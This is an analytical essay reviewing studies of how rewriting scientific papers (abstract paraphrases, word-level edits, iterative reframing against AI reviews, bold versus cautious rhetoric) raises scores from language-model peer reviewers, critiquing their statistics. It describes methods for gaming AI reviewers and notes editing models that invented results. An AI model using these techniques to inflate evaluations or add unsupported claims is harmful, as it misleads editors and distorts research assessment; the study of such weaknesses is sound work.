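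The Oxford-led team also reports a looser success rate, which counts any rise in the average of the eight ratings. More than 60% of papers passed. But if the original and the three rewrites were equally good, the original would have the highest average only a quarter of the time, so 75% of papers would appear to improve by chance. Ties, which are common when reviewers give whole-number ratings, would lower that figure, but a 60% success rate is still not good evidence that the edits worked.

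The 38% figure is much better evidence, because it counts only papers that passed a significance test at the 5% level. One useless rewrite would pass about 5% of the time. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

All three tests used the same ratings of the original, so they were not independent. If those ratings happened to be too low, all three rewrites would look good at once. This makes the chance of at least one false success for each paper slightly lower than 14%. On 80 papers, luck should produce at most about 11 successes, and the team found about 30. The rewrites clearly raised some scores, but up to a third of the successes could be false.

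This comparison assumes that the final ratings came from new reviews, not the ones used to choose the abstract. The team collected a different number of ratings at each stage, which suggests that the reviews were new. The transfer tests depend less on this assumption, since they used reviewers or instructions that played no part in choosing the abstract.

### Averages over successes

The team reports average gains of 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT, counting only the successful papers. If 38% of papers gained 1.31 points and the others stayed the same on average, the average gain over all papers would be about 0.5 points. For GPT it would be about 0.33. Those figures are close to the 0.45 points that Baumann and colleagues found for rewriting the whole paper once.

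Even for the successful papers, the averages are probably too high. A paper counts as a success only if its measured gain is large compared with the noise, so papers with lucky ratings are more likely to be included. The size of this bias depends on how consistent the reviewer is.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) had several models review the same papers ten times each. The ratings of one paper typically had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The abstract experiment used different models from the same families, so these figures are only a rough guide.

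With eight ratings of each version, the standard error of the difference is half the standard deviation. A measured gain would need to be about 0.4 points to be significant for the steadier reviewer and about 1.0 for the noisier one. If a rewrite truly added 0.5 points to every paper, about 20% of papers would show a significant gain with the noisier reviewer, and those gains would average about 1.4 points. With three rewrites per paper, more papers would show one. A uniform half-point effect could therefore produce results much like those reported for Gemini.

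This selection may also explain two patterns in the transfer tests. Success rates fell with a new reviewer, but the average gain among successes hardly changed. That average did depend on which company's model was reviewing, and was larger whenever it was Gemini. Both patterns would follow if the reviewer's noise sets the minimum gain that counts as a success.

### Higher scores for soundness

The AI reviewers also scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. Among the successful papers, the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation.

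A better abstract most obviously justifies a higher presentation score. Soundness depends on the methods and evidence, which were identical in both versions. If the reviewers had only been responding to clearer writing, presentation should have risen most. It did not, which suggests that the new abstract changed what they concluded about the research. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that reframing whole papers raises AI scores far more than polishing their prose does.

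The team also measured fluency by how predictable each abstract was to GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Fresh summaries were slightly less predictable than the originals, and the other two kinds showed no obvious change. The team concludes that the rewrites worked for some reason other than making the text easier to read.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because predictable text isn't necessarily clear. "Adds 2.1 and 0.3 points on two photo datasets" is less predictable than "Our method achieves strong results" but tells the reader much more. A fresh summary could have helped the reviewer find a real contribution that was buried in the original abstract. A better test would be to score soundness and contribution separately for rewrites that keep the same meaning, and average each score over all papers, because those rewrites shouldn't add information.

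### Kaneko's paraphrases

Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had tested same-meaning rewrites on a larger scale in January. Kaneko selected 640 manuscripts, 128 for each of five conferences, that the conferences had not accepted and that AI reviewers scored below half the maximum. Five models paraphrased the abstracts, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the full papers.

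On the ICLR manuscripts, the average rating out of 10 was 4.2 with the original abstract and 4.6 after ordinary paraphrasing. When Kaneko chose paraphrases by their review scores, the average rose to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the editing model and how much of the paper it was given. The highest averages were well above human reviewers' ratings of the same manuscripts, though the human reviewers had read only the originals.

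Kaneko doesn't make clear whether the winning paraphrases received new reviews. If they did not, part of the gain is luck. If 250 equally good versions were each scored by the average of eight ratings, the highest score would be about 0.5 points too high with the steadier reviewer described above, and 1.2 points too high with the noisier one. There were just as many ordinary paraphrases, but Kaneko doesn't explain whether the 4.6 is an average or the result of choosing the best.

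Scores from models that took no part in the selection avoid this problem, because their lucky scores could not have influenced it. Across the five conferences, the originals had an average rating of 2.7. The rewrites averaged 4.2 to 4.5 when rated by the model used for selection and 3.2 to 3.8 when rated by a different model, so between about 30% and 60% of the gain remained. This share is more informative than the number of points, because the averages mix rating scales with different maximums.

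The experiment also gives better evidence than the laundering study on whether models favour their own writing. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 raised their scores clearly more for paraphrases they had written themselves, and Gemini 2.5 raised its scores slightly more. Paraphrases by other models also raised the scores they gave, so self-preference explains only part of the effect.

### Did the paraphrases keep their meaning?

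Kaneko asked three PhD students to compare 64 of the new abstracts with the originals. They gave 2 if the meaning was exactly the same, 1 if some claims or details had changed, and 0 if the meaning was completely different. Their average scores were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8 for the new abstracts and 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5 for ordinary paraphrases, and the difference was not significant. Abstracts from a method not designed to preserve meaning averaged 0.5 to 0.7.

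This check is useful because the Oxford-led experiment had no human equivalent, and the model that did the rewriting also judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. But an average of 1.7 means that some abstracts were rated below 2. If nobody gave a 0, each student found some change of meaning in roughly 20% to 30% of the abstracts. Those changes may have been trivial, or they may have been what raised the scores. Comparing the score gains of abstracts rated 1 and 2 would help to settle this.

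Kaneko's students also judged whether two abstracts meant the same thing, not how good the research was. They might have agreed that two abstracts were equivalent and still had a higher opinion of the paper after reading one than after reading the other. Their answers support the claim that the wording hadn't changed much, but don't measure *V*.

### Changing single words

In an earlier paper, *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) made much smaller edits, changing letters, punctuation, words or sentence style anywhere in a paper. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 on 523 ICLR papers and report success rates of 71% to 92%.

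These rates are much less impressive than they sound. Each model gave eight scores from 1 to 10, and a one-point rise in their total, out of 80, counted as a success. The average rise was 2.4 to 4.7 points, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6 per score. Lin and colleagues also chose the highest-scoring version from dozens of attempts, but did not run a control that scored the unedited paper as many times and kept its highest score.

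Adding spelling errors succeeded 81% to 91% of the time, about as often as replacing words with near-synonyms or rewriting sentences in the style of the Bible. Since AI reviewers are unlikely to favor spelling errors as much as other edits, much of the gain probably came from picking the highest of many scores that varied by chance, and the type of edit probably hardly mattered.

Some of the edits also altered the science. In one published example, a program replaced "implicit relation discovery" with "explicit relation discovery", reversing the meaning. In another, it replaced "model" with "paragon", which makes the sentence absurd.

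Lin and colleagues tested whether 31 graduate students would notice such edits. When asked which of two papers had been altered by the program that wrote "explicit", the students were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When told that a paper had been edited in this way, they found the edited paragraph 8% of the time. These results don't show that the meaning survived, because a reader can miss an edit that changes a claim if the new claim is plausible.

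A high score from a program that compares texts doesn't show that the meaning is unchanged either. BERTScore, which compares words in their contexts, gave the sentences altered by the same rewriting program an average similarity of 0.98 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Kaneko also used BERTScore, and accepted paraphrases that scored at least 0.85. A paraphrase that reverses the meaning by changing one word could easily pass, so the human check is more important.

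### Novelty claims in published abstracts

Most of these experiments used computer science papers, and researchers don't normally choose the wording of their abstracts by testing it on an AI reviewer. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, looked for a similar pattern in 99,245 journal articles from nearly all fields. British universities had submitted these articles to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of research quality. ChatGPT models scored each article on the REF's scale of one to four stars, using only its title and abstract.

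About 17.5% of the abstracts contained a phrase such as "the first time" or "a novel approach". Their overall scores were 0.08 to 0.11 points higher, depending on the broad research area. In health and life sciences, originality scores were 0.12 points higher, while rigour scores were almost the same.

Researchers who do original work have good reason to call it new, so the phrases may not have caused the higher scores. Kousha and Thelwall tried to allow for this by comparing ChatGPT's rankings with the REF's own results. In 33 of 34 fields, ChatGPT was more favourable to abstracts with novelty phrases. However, the REF had deleted its scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall used each department's average. This method would make an original article from an average department look overrated even if ChatGPT had judged it correctly.

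The study is therefore weak evidence that novelty phrases raise scores, though it suggests how large the effect could be in ordinary published work. A tenth of a star is small, but it might matter to a university that used such scores to rank thousands of similar articles.

### Would an editor be misled?

The Oxford-led team warns that inflated AI reviews could shift editors from rejecting papers towards accepting them. It adds that AI ratings became more consistent after new summaries and rewrites that kept the same meaning, which might make an editor trust the ratings more. Some of that consistency may come from counting only the successes, because a paper passes the significance test more easily when its new ratings agree.

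The warning is plausible but untested, since no editors took part in the experiment. Few AAAI-26 committee members told Biswas and colleagues that an AI review had changed their view, but people can be influenced without realising it, and those reviews contained no ratings. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) linked AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 to higher scores and acceptance rates, which suggests that such reviews can affect decisions. To measure the effect of the abstract, researchers would have to give editors the same paper and human reviews, vary only which abstract the AI reviewer had read, and compare the editors' decisions.

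## Reframing a paper while its evidence is locked

Rewriting whole papers raised AI scores but sometimes added invented results, while rewriting only the abstract left most of the framing unchanged. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid both problems in an experiment published in June 2026. Their editing models could rewrite a paper from abstract to conclusion but could not change its data, figures, proofs or other evidence.

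### Five hundred preprints and three AI reviewers

The test set contained more than 500 preprints (papers posted online before publication) in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, the newest from April 2026. The researchers excluded work already published in a journal or at a conference, because a language model may have seen it in training. They also excluded papers that AI reviewers scored very low or well above the acceptance threshold, so the results apply to middling papers.

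The AI reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, all released in 2025. They read the finished PDF with ICLR's reviewer guidelines and wrote three independent reviews of each version. The same model also edited the paper in response to the reviews, for up to eight rounds. It kept a revision only if the reviews were more favourable overall than those of the best version so far.

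The table gives the average overall ratings. For comparison, it includes the ratings that the same AI reviewers gave to 64 unedited papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025.

| AI reviewer | Preprints before | Preprints after | Gain | Gained at least 1 point | Rejected ICLR papers | Accepted ICLR papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | +1.47 | 87.0% | 5.14 | 6.08 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | +1.24 | 79.8% | 5.37 | 6.31 |
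| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | +0.91 | 58.4% | 5.26 | 6.43 |

Averaged over the three reviewers, ratings rose by 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. With the Claude reviewers, reframing raised the average preprint to about the level of a paper that ICLR had rejected. GPT-5-mini rated the average reframed preprint about two-thirds of the way from the rejected papers to the accepted ones. This comparison is rough because the models may have seen the ICLR papers in training.

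A paper can gain a point and still not be acceptable. The review form allowed ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and a paper that moves from 3 to 5 is still below the threshold. The uneven steps also make a one-point gain easier for weaker papers. Moving two of three reviews up one level is enough if all three start at 3, but not if they start at 5, because the next level is only 6. This may partly explain why GPT-5-mini, which gave the highest initial ratings, had the fewest papers that gained a point.

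Luck explains little of the gain. When a model reviewed the same file repeatedly, its ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28 points, so choosing the highest-rated of eight equally good versions would add at most about a quarter of a point. But this estimate comes from repeated reviews of identical text. Ratings of two equally good versions could differ by more if the reviewer reacts to an irrelevant phrase, and choosing the highest-rated version would favor those chance differences too.

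A reviewer that wasn't used to choose the edits gives a better test. On a subset of papers, ratings rose by an average of 1.42 points with the reviewer used during editing and 0.88 with a different one. The gains varied a lot between models. Sonnet 4's ratings rose by 1.93 points for papers edited with Sonnet 4.5 as the reviewer, while Sonnet 4.5's ratings rose by only 0.13 for papers edited with GPT-5-mini as the reviewer.

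Sonnet 4.5 also rated the edited papers higher under the review guidelines of two other machine-learning conferences, by 0.60 points for NeurIPS and 0.53 for ICML. Both use a scale from 1 to 6, so these gains are nearly as large, relative to the scale, as the 1.20 points under ICLR's guidelines.

### One rewrite against many

Yang and colleagues also tried simpler kinds of rewriting on a subset of the papers. One was a single rewrite, which reproduces the paper laundering that Baumann and colleagues tested. Another changed only the abstract and was based on Kaneko's method.

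| Kind of rewriting | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper, once | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Abstract only, over several rounds | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Whole paper, over several rounds, with a fixed set of edits | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Whole paper, over several rounds, with edits chosen to suit the reviews | +1.53 | +1.02 |

A single rewrite achieved at most about a quarter of the full gain. Repeating the same few kinds of edit throughout the paper achieved a little over half.

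Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to choosing edits that address the reviewer's specific complaints. That may be right, but the full method also had a stricter rule for discarding revisions that did not help, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The stricter rule may matter more, since *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* found that a second rewrite guided by a review did not reliably beat an unguided one.

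Hatzel and colleagues found a much weaker effect for cosmetic editing, which also suggests that discarding edits that don't raise the score helps. Their system carried each round's edits into the next without checking whether the score had gone up, so a harmful edit could stay in the paper. But it also used a smaller model and prohibited substantive changes, which could also explain the weaker effect.

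### Reframing against polishing

To compare kinds of edit, Yang and colleagues counted how often the system kept a revision that included each kind.

| Kind of edit | Purpose | Revisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Repositioning against related work | Show how the paper differs from earlier research | 49.3% |
| Fuller discussion | Analyse the existing results at greater length | 44.9% |
| Less self-deprecation | Remove words such as "modest" and "preliminary" | 40.0% |
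| Reframed abstract | Make the summary more specific and compelling | 37.4% |
| Stronger contribution list | Make the claimed contributions easy to find | 36.8% |
| *All revisions* | | *30.8%* |
| Table formatting | Make results easier to compare | 29.8% |
| Local polishing | Fix awkward or repetitive sentences | 27.8% |
| Algorithm boxes | Set out a method as numbered steps | 26.5% |

The system kept revisions slightly less often than average when they included polishing, and far more often when they repositioned the paper. This suggests that the AI reviewers were not mainly rewarding readable prose. In the abstract experiment, too, scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation.

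The researchers class removing self-deprecation as surface editing, yet it did better than two kinds of reframing. It has more in common with reframing than with fixing a clumsy sentence, because deleting a word like "preliminary" changes how much confidence a reader places in a result.

The percentages don't isolate the effect of each kind of edit, because most revisions combined several. The first successful revision of a paper contained nearly three of the top five kinds on average, judging by how often each appeared. If a revision repositions the paper and also polishes a paragraph, both kinds of edit are credited when the system keeps it, even if the polishing did nothing.

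The editing model also chose its edits in response to the reviews. It may have turned to polishing in later rounds, when it had used up the better options and a revision had to beat a higher score. If so, polishing would look weak partly because the model tried it late.

Such counts can be misleading. Contribution lists appeared in 87.2% of first successful revisions, and Yang and colleagues describe them as the edit that enables the others. But if a model adds a contribution list in nearly every early round, nearly every early success will have one, whether or not it helps.

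A better test makes one kind of change at a time and compares the results. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* did this with five AI reviewers and likewise found that the framing of evidence and novelty affected scores much more than vocabulary and syntax did. Only one of the five had also been used by Yang and colleagues. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that reframing affects scores more than polishing does, but not to rely on the exact ranking in the table.

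### More praise, but not always less criticism

Yang and colleagues had a model compare the reviews of each revision with those of the original paper and score the changes in praise and criticism separately. Praise grew stronger in 86.1% of rounds and weaker in 12.4%. Criticism grew milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. In 18.4% of rounds, the reviews contained both stronger praise and harsher criticism.

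The researchers conclude that rewriting a paper wins praise from AI reviewers more easily than it resolves their criticisms. A likely reason is that an edit can give the reviewer a new strength to list, such as a clearly stated contribution, but cannot supply a missing experiment. A paragraph defending the omission may even draw attention to it. Among the revisions the system discarded, 79.9% had still earned stronger praise, while 45.3% had drawn harsher criticism.

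In 15.8% of the rounds in which the overall rating rose, the criticism also became more severe. An editor who looked only at the ratings would think such a paper had improved and would miss the harsher criticism in the written reviews.

Two reviews of the same unedited paper also differ, and if the differences were due to chance, the second would be harsher about half the time. The 31.6% figure is below that, so the edits did soften criticism on balance, though less reliably than they increased praise.

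The judge is another weakness. The main text describes it as separate from the reviewers and editors, but the appendix identifies it as Sonnet 4.5, which filled both roles in part of the experiment. The judge was also not blinded to which review belonged to the edited paper. In a test on pairs of human reviews where the second was always less favourable, it recognised this 85% to 97% of the time, so it does not automatically prefer the later version. But the ratings in those pairs differed by at least three points, and most changes in the experiment were probably subtler.

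### From 3 to 6 with the same two datasets

Yang and colleagues follow one paper in detail. It proposes a measure of how much information survives when data with many variables are compressed into a few, and tests the measure on two datasets with five compression methods. Sonnet 4.5 first rated the paper 3, a clear rejection, and listed six weaknesses. It rated the edited version 6, just above the acceptance threshold, and raised its scores for soundness, presentation and contribution from 2 to 3 each. The editing did not change the datasets, methods or numerical results.

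| Criticism of the original | What the edit did | Review of the edited paper |
|---|---|---|
| Only two datasets | Called them "complementary data regimes" | Praised the experiments as comprehensive, but still called their scope narrow |
| No comparison with other information-based measures | Explained why one such comparison would be impractical | Milder criticism |
| Theory not rigorously established | Restated a known mathematical bound as a formal proposition | Milder criticism |
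| No analysis of computing cost | Added an analysis | No criticism |
| Results very similar to those of an existing measure | Presented the two measures as complementary | No criticism |
| No clear guidance for users | Expanded the discussion | Praise for practical usefulness |

The most revealing example is the two datasets. The original review said that a leading conference would expect more than two. The edited paper described the same two as complementary, and the new review repeated that description and praised "comprehensive experimental validation". The description may be fair, since Yang and colleagues mention both synthetic and real-world data, but the edit added no datasets and nothing in it justified "comprehensive". The reviewer seems to have treated the number of datasets as both a strength and a weakness without noticing the conflict.

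The missing comparison is a simpler case of a limitation that only appears to be addressed. The model added an explanation of why the comparison would be difficult, and the reviewer softened its complaint, although nobody had run the comparison. A good explanation deserves some credit, but the model wrote this one after reading the criticism, and nothing suggests that the paper's authors had ever considered the comparison and rejected it.

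The edited paper also disclosed some limitations, and the two new weaknesses in the second review matched them. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) had already found that AI reviews agree with the limitations authors disclose much more closely than human reviews do. It warned that authors could disclose easily fixed problems to steer the reviewer away from serious ones. This is awkward for conferences, which want authors to be open about limitations, because the reviewer has to check whether authors have disclosed the important ones.

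Yang and colleagues go too far in maintaining that the edits resolved none of the six criticisms. The reviewer had complained that the paper lacked an analysis of computing cost, and the edited paper contained one. If that analysis was correct, dropping the complaint was reasonable. The new proposition also stretches the rule against changing proofs, even though it added no new mathematics.

Not all the claimed upgrades in praise hold up either. One pairs a remark that the theory was "conceptually interesting" with later praise for something else, the systematic comparison of the measure with existing ones. The example's 3-point gain is also unusually large, since the average gain with Sonnet 4.5 was 1.24 points.

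### Where the gains level off

Ratings levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete experimental gaps, such as tests on a single dataset or none on real-world problems. Most of the improvement from reframing came in the first few rounds. The AI reviewers evidently still gave some weight to missing experiments, even after further rewriting.

The plateau is just below the acceptance threshold. Three reviews that average 5.3 could be two 5s and a 6. After editing, both Claude reviewers' average ratings were also in this range, so a typical paper may have stopped there. The paper with two datasets got a 6, so the plateau isn't a strict ceiling. A paper can also benefit without reaching the threshold, since a rise from 3 to 5 in one review lifts its average.

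### Did the edits improve the papers?

Better positioning and fuller discussion can be real improvements. ICLR asks its reviewers whether an approach is "well-placed in the literature", so a paper that explains its relation to earlier work more clearly should get a better review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, makes the same point. Repositioning may clarify what is new or merely make the same contribution sound larger, and a higher score alone doesn't show which happened.

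Most human readers also preferred the papers that Zhao and colleagues revised through a similar cycle, which the researchers presented as a tool for clearer writing. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, clarification backed by evidence was among the author replies associated with higher scores from human reviewers, while vague or evasive replies tended to leave scores unchanged.

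Yang and colleagues accept that there is no clear line between clarification and manipulation, but they answer that the reviewers changed their opinion of the science as well as the writing. The two datasets support this well, because clearer writing cannot turn a small number of datasets into comprehensive testing. The argument is weaker for repositioning, the most successful kind of edit, because it may have pointed out something new in the work that the original left out. Settling this would require checking the added novelty claims against the literature.

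A human audit shows that the claims changed. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original, and scored each aspect from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same).

| Aspect of the paper | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Experimental setup | 1.93 |
| Method | 1.87 |
| Core contribution | 1.63 |
| Results and evidence | 1.60 |
| Conclusions and main claims | 0.97 |

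Twenty of the 30 pairs kept their scientific content by the researchers' own standard. Yang and colleagues interpret the pattern of scores as evidence that the framing changed while the science stayed the same, and the high scores for setup and method support this. But the main claims scored 0.97, which means they were, on average, partly different. The score for results is also lower than one would expect, given that the rules prohibited changing them. The annotators may have been strict, and having them score pairs of identical papers would have shown how strict they were.

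The audit makes it less likely that clearer writing explains the whole gain. It doesn't show whether the new claims were false, because the annotators judged whether the claims had changed, not whether the evidence supported them. Narrowing an exaggerated claim would have lowered the score as much as exaggerating a modest one.

AI reviewers may not be able to make that distinction. Wang and colleagues describe roughly the reverse of this experiment, in which Dycke and Gurevych made 391 edits that broke the link between a paper's claims and its evidence, and 540 harmless edits for comparison. The automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edit. A reviewer that misses a broken argument probably can't be trusted to reward only the reframing that the evidence supports.

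Agreement from a second AI reviewer doesn't prove that a paper has improved either, because the same framing can raise both scores. *AppliedScientist* (2026) presents a system that revises papers over several rounds of AI review. A separate AI reviewer that took no part in the revisions also scored the later versions higher, and the paper treats this as a sign of real gains in quality. The agreement suggests that the system had not merely learned one reviewer's quirks. But the reframed preprints, which contained no new experiments, also got higher ratings from models that had played no part in editing them.

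## Six kinds of rhetorical change, each pushed in both directions

Most revisions that Yang and colleagues tested combined several kinds of edit. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, published in August 2026, Ming Li, Chenguang Wang and colleagues changed six features of scientific writing one at a time. They had editing models increase each feature in one version of a paper and reduce it in another.

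The researchers used 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of average human rating, ranging from clear rejects to some of the conference's best papers. Two editing models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each wrote 12 versions of every paper, plus further versions that combined or repeated the edits. Including the originals, there were 4,200 manuscripts. Five AI reviewers (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) scored them under two sets of instructions and produced 42,396 usable reviews.

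Each AI reviewer usually read a manuscript only once under each set of instructions, so the scores of single papers are noisy. The averages are much steadier because the average for each edit combines about 2,400 comparisons, from 120 papers, two editing models, five reviewers and two sets of instructions.

### The six features

The pairs of sentences below apply each edit to the invented study of image classifiers. Both sentences in a pair are consistent with what the study found.

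| Feature | Turned up | Turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: how firmly the paper claims to be new | "We are the first to train image classifiers with this weighting" | "To our knowledge, this weighting has not yet appeared in work on images" |
| Evidence emphasis: how much the paper stresses its advantage in the results | "The weighting beats ordinary training by 2.1 points on one dataset and 0.3 on the other" | "Accuracy was 82.1% and 71.3% with the weighting, and 80.0% and 71.0% without it" |
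| Scope: how widely the paper says the result applies | "The weighting can raise the accuracy of image classifiers" | "The weighting raised average accuracy on the two photo datasets we tested" |
| Contribution signposting: how clearly the paper labels its contributions | "We make two contributions: a weighting for images, and tests on two datasets" | "We adapt the weighting to images and test it on two datasets" |
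| Technical register: how formal the technical descriptions are | "Each image's weight in the loss function increases with its past error rate" | "Pictures that the classifier often gets wrong count for more in training" |
| Complexity of language: how elaborate the words and sentences are | "Although the weighting enhances accuracy, it necessitates protracted training" | "The weighting raises accuracy but makes training slower" |

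For the first five features, "up" is the direction an ambitious author might choose. For the sixth, the researchers counted more elaborate language as "up", though most writing guides would recommend plainer language.

### Subtracting one version from the other

Suppose an editing model makes a paper's novelty claims bolder and the score rises. The bolder claims may be the cause, but the model has also rewritten much of the paper. It may have fixed clumsy sentences, or the reviewer may like the way models write. The original paper's score could also have been low by chance.

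Let *r* stand for all of these side effects, *u* for the gain from turning a feature up and *d* for the loss from turning it down. The two edited versions then differ from the original by

up: *r* + *u*, and down: *r* − *d*.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *u* + *d*. The side effects cancel if they are about the same in both versions. Any luck in the original's score also cancels, because both versions are compared with the same original.

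For evidence emphasis, the average changes were +0.289 and −0.303 points, so the difference is

0.289 − (−0.303) = 0.592.

The table gives the same calculation for all six features. The last column counts the papers whose "up" version had the higher average score.

| Feature | Turned up | Turned down | Difference | Papers favouring "up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence emphasis | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.59 | 116 of 120 |
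| Novelty | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.54 | 117 |
| Scope | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.43 | 113 |
| Contribution signposting | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.14 | 79 |
| Technical register | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.11 | 73 |
| Complexity of language | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.01 | 62 |

The signposting results show why the downward versions were worth making. Turning signposting up helped papers about as much (+0.192) as turning novelty up (+0.187). But papers also gained slightly when the editing model removed signposts, so part of the gain had nothing to do with signposting. When the downward result is subtracted from the upward one, the effect of novelty is almost four times that of signposting.

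The 0.59-point difference is between two edited versions, so it overstates what an author could gain. Playing up the evidence in an existing paper should add about 0.29 points. Still, the difference between the versions is large enough to affect decisions. Ratings of 6 or above, the accepting side of the scale, were 13 percentage points more common with the evidence played up than with it played down. The gap was 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope.

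AI reviewers preferred the bolder versions about as much for papers that humans had rated highly as for papers that humans had rated poorly.

Elaborate language had almost no effect on the AI reviewers' overall rating, whereas Armstrong found long ago that management academics thought less of simplified passages. Under the standard instructions, the AI reviewers gave the simpler versions slightly higher presentation scores, by 0.07 on a scale from 1 to 4.

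### Broader claims and higher soundness scores

The other criterion scores suggest that the bolder versions changed what the reviewers believed about the research. These are the differences between the "up" and "down" versions under the standard instructions, again on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Feature | Presentation | Soundness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Evidence emphasis | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
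| Scope | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The presentation score moved least, even though the edits changed only the presentation. The experiment that rewrote only abstracts showed the same pattern, but this one is better designed because its averages include every paper, not only the successes.

The strangest result is for scope, where versions with broader claims scored slightly higher on soundness than versions with narrower ones. Broader claims need more evidence, so broadening them without changing the experiments should lower soundness or, at best, leave it unchanged. An author who limited a claim to the two datasets tested would have got no credit for it on soundness, the criterion where it ought to count most.

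### What caution costs

For two of the three features that mattered, cautious wording lowered scores more than bold wording raised them. Weakening novelty claims lowered scores by 0.35 points, while strengthening them raised scores by 0.19. For scope, the loss was 0.29 and the gain 0.14. For evidence emphasis, the loss and gain were about equal. Li, Wang and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may be penalising authors whose caution is appropriate.

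More than half of this asymmetry comes from one reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, which tended to lower its scores for edited papers whichever way the edit went. This makes every loss look bigger and every gain smaller. Without that reviewer, the average loss and gain would be about 0.32 and 0.25 for novelty, and 0.26 and 0.20 for scope. Cautious edits would still lower scores more than bold edits raised them, but only by a little.

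The editing models may also have had more room to tone papers down than to make them more assertive. Authors who want to get into ICLR already write fairly assertively, and the upward edits had to stay within what the evidence supported, while a model can add "may" to almost any sentence. The downward versions could therefore have moved further from the originals than the upward ones, and would then lose more than the upward ones gained even if reviewers responded equally to changes of the same size in either direction.

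The main problem remains that the reviewers consistently preferred the bolder of two accounts of the same work. The averages don't show which account was more accurate, so they can't show whether this preference was a mistake. When the cautious edit corrected an overclaim in the original, the reviewer penalized the paper for becoming more accurate.

Caution can also raise AI scores, as the qualifications that Liao and colleagues studied did. AI reviewers may reward a qualification that answers a specific objection, because it leaves them less to criticise, but penalise toning down the claims throughout a paper, because that leaves them less to praise. This would explain why caution raises scores in some cases and lowers them in others, though no experiment has compared the two kinds directly.

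Bold papers may do better with human readers too. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) examined 8,485 ICLR submissions and found that visionary or confident framing predicted more citations and media mentions, even after controlling for reviewers' scores. The paper uses those scores as a proxy for quality, but they are a poor one, so the link may partly or wholly reflect better research that also sounds more confident.

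### How firmly the experiment held the science fixed

The editing models had more freedom here than in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. They could rewrite captions, rearrange tables and change how the paper presented its results, including some numerical and mathematical expressions. The researchers instructed them to preserve the methods, the reported values and the findings. A program then checked that citations, labels, links to figures, standard equation blocks, code and the bibliography were intact, and the researchers discarded any version that still failed after repairs.

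The program would not detect if a model changed a number in the running text or dropped a sentence that compared the method with a rival. Only the instructions guarded against such changes. The researchers chose this loose control because they wanted the edits to reach the whole paper.

The result for evidence emphasis is the most exposed to this weakness. A model told to play down a paper's advantage may well cut some comparisons, which gives the reviewer less information as well as a less favourable account. The subtraction doesn't correct for this, because it cancels only side effects that both versions share. If the "up" edits added unsupported statements and the "down" edits removed true ones, both errors would increase the difference. Changed content could therefore account for some of the 0.59 points.

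Novelty and scope depend less on how a paper reports its numbers, so this problem probably affects them less. Yang and colleagues also found that reframing raised AI scores when the evidence was held fixed, so lost or invented content probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

### Low scores rise and high scores fall

The score an AI reviewer gave the original paper was the strongest predictor of whether that reviewer scored the edited version higher or lower. The table shows this for evidence emphasis under the standard instructions. A paper can appear in more than one row because different reviewers gave it different scores.

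| AI rating of the original | Papers | Evidence played up | Evidence played down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 20 | +1.05 | +0.78 |
| 4–5 | 78 | +0.21 | −0.17 |
| 6–7 | 114 | +0.41 | −0.11 |
| 8–10 | 104 | −0.19 | −0.67 |

Under both sets of instructions, all 12 edits raised the scores of papers that started in the lowest group and lowered the scores of papers that started in the highest group. Papers in the lowest group gained about three-quarters of a point even when the edit made their results sound less impressive, and papers in the highest group lost points even when the edit made their results sound better.

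Much of this is probably regression to the mean. Suppose 90 papers are equally good, and a reviewer's ratings of each would average 6 over many readings, but on any one reading the reviewer gives a random third of them a 4, a third a 6 and a third an 8. If the reviewer rereads the same papers, unedited, the 30 that got a 4 will now average about 6, an apparent gain of two points. The 30 that got an 8 will seem to lose two points. The average over all 90 papers is about 6 both times.

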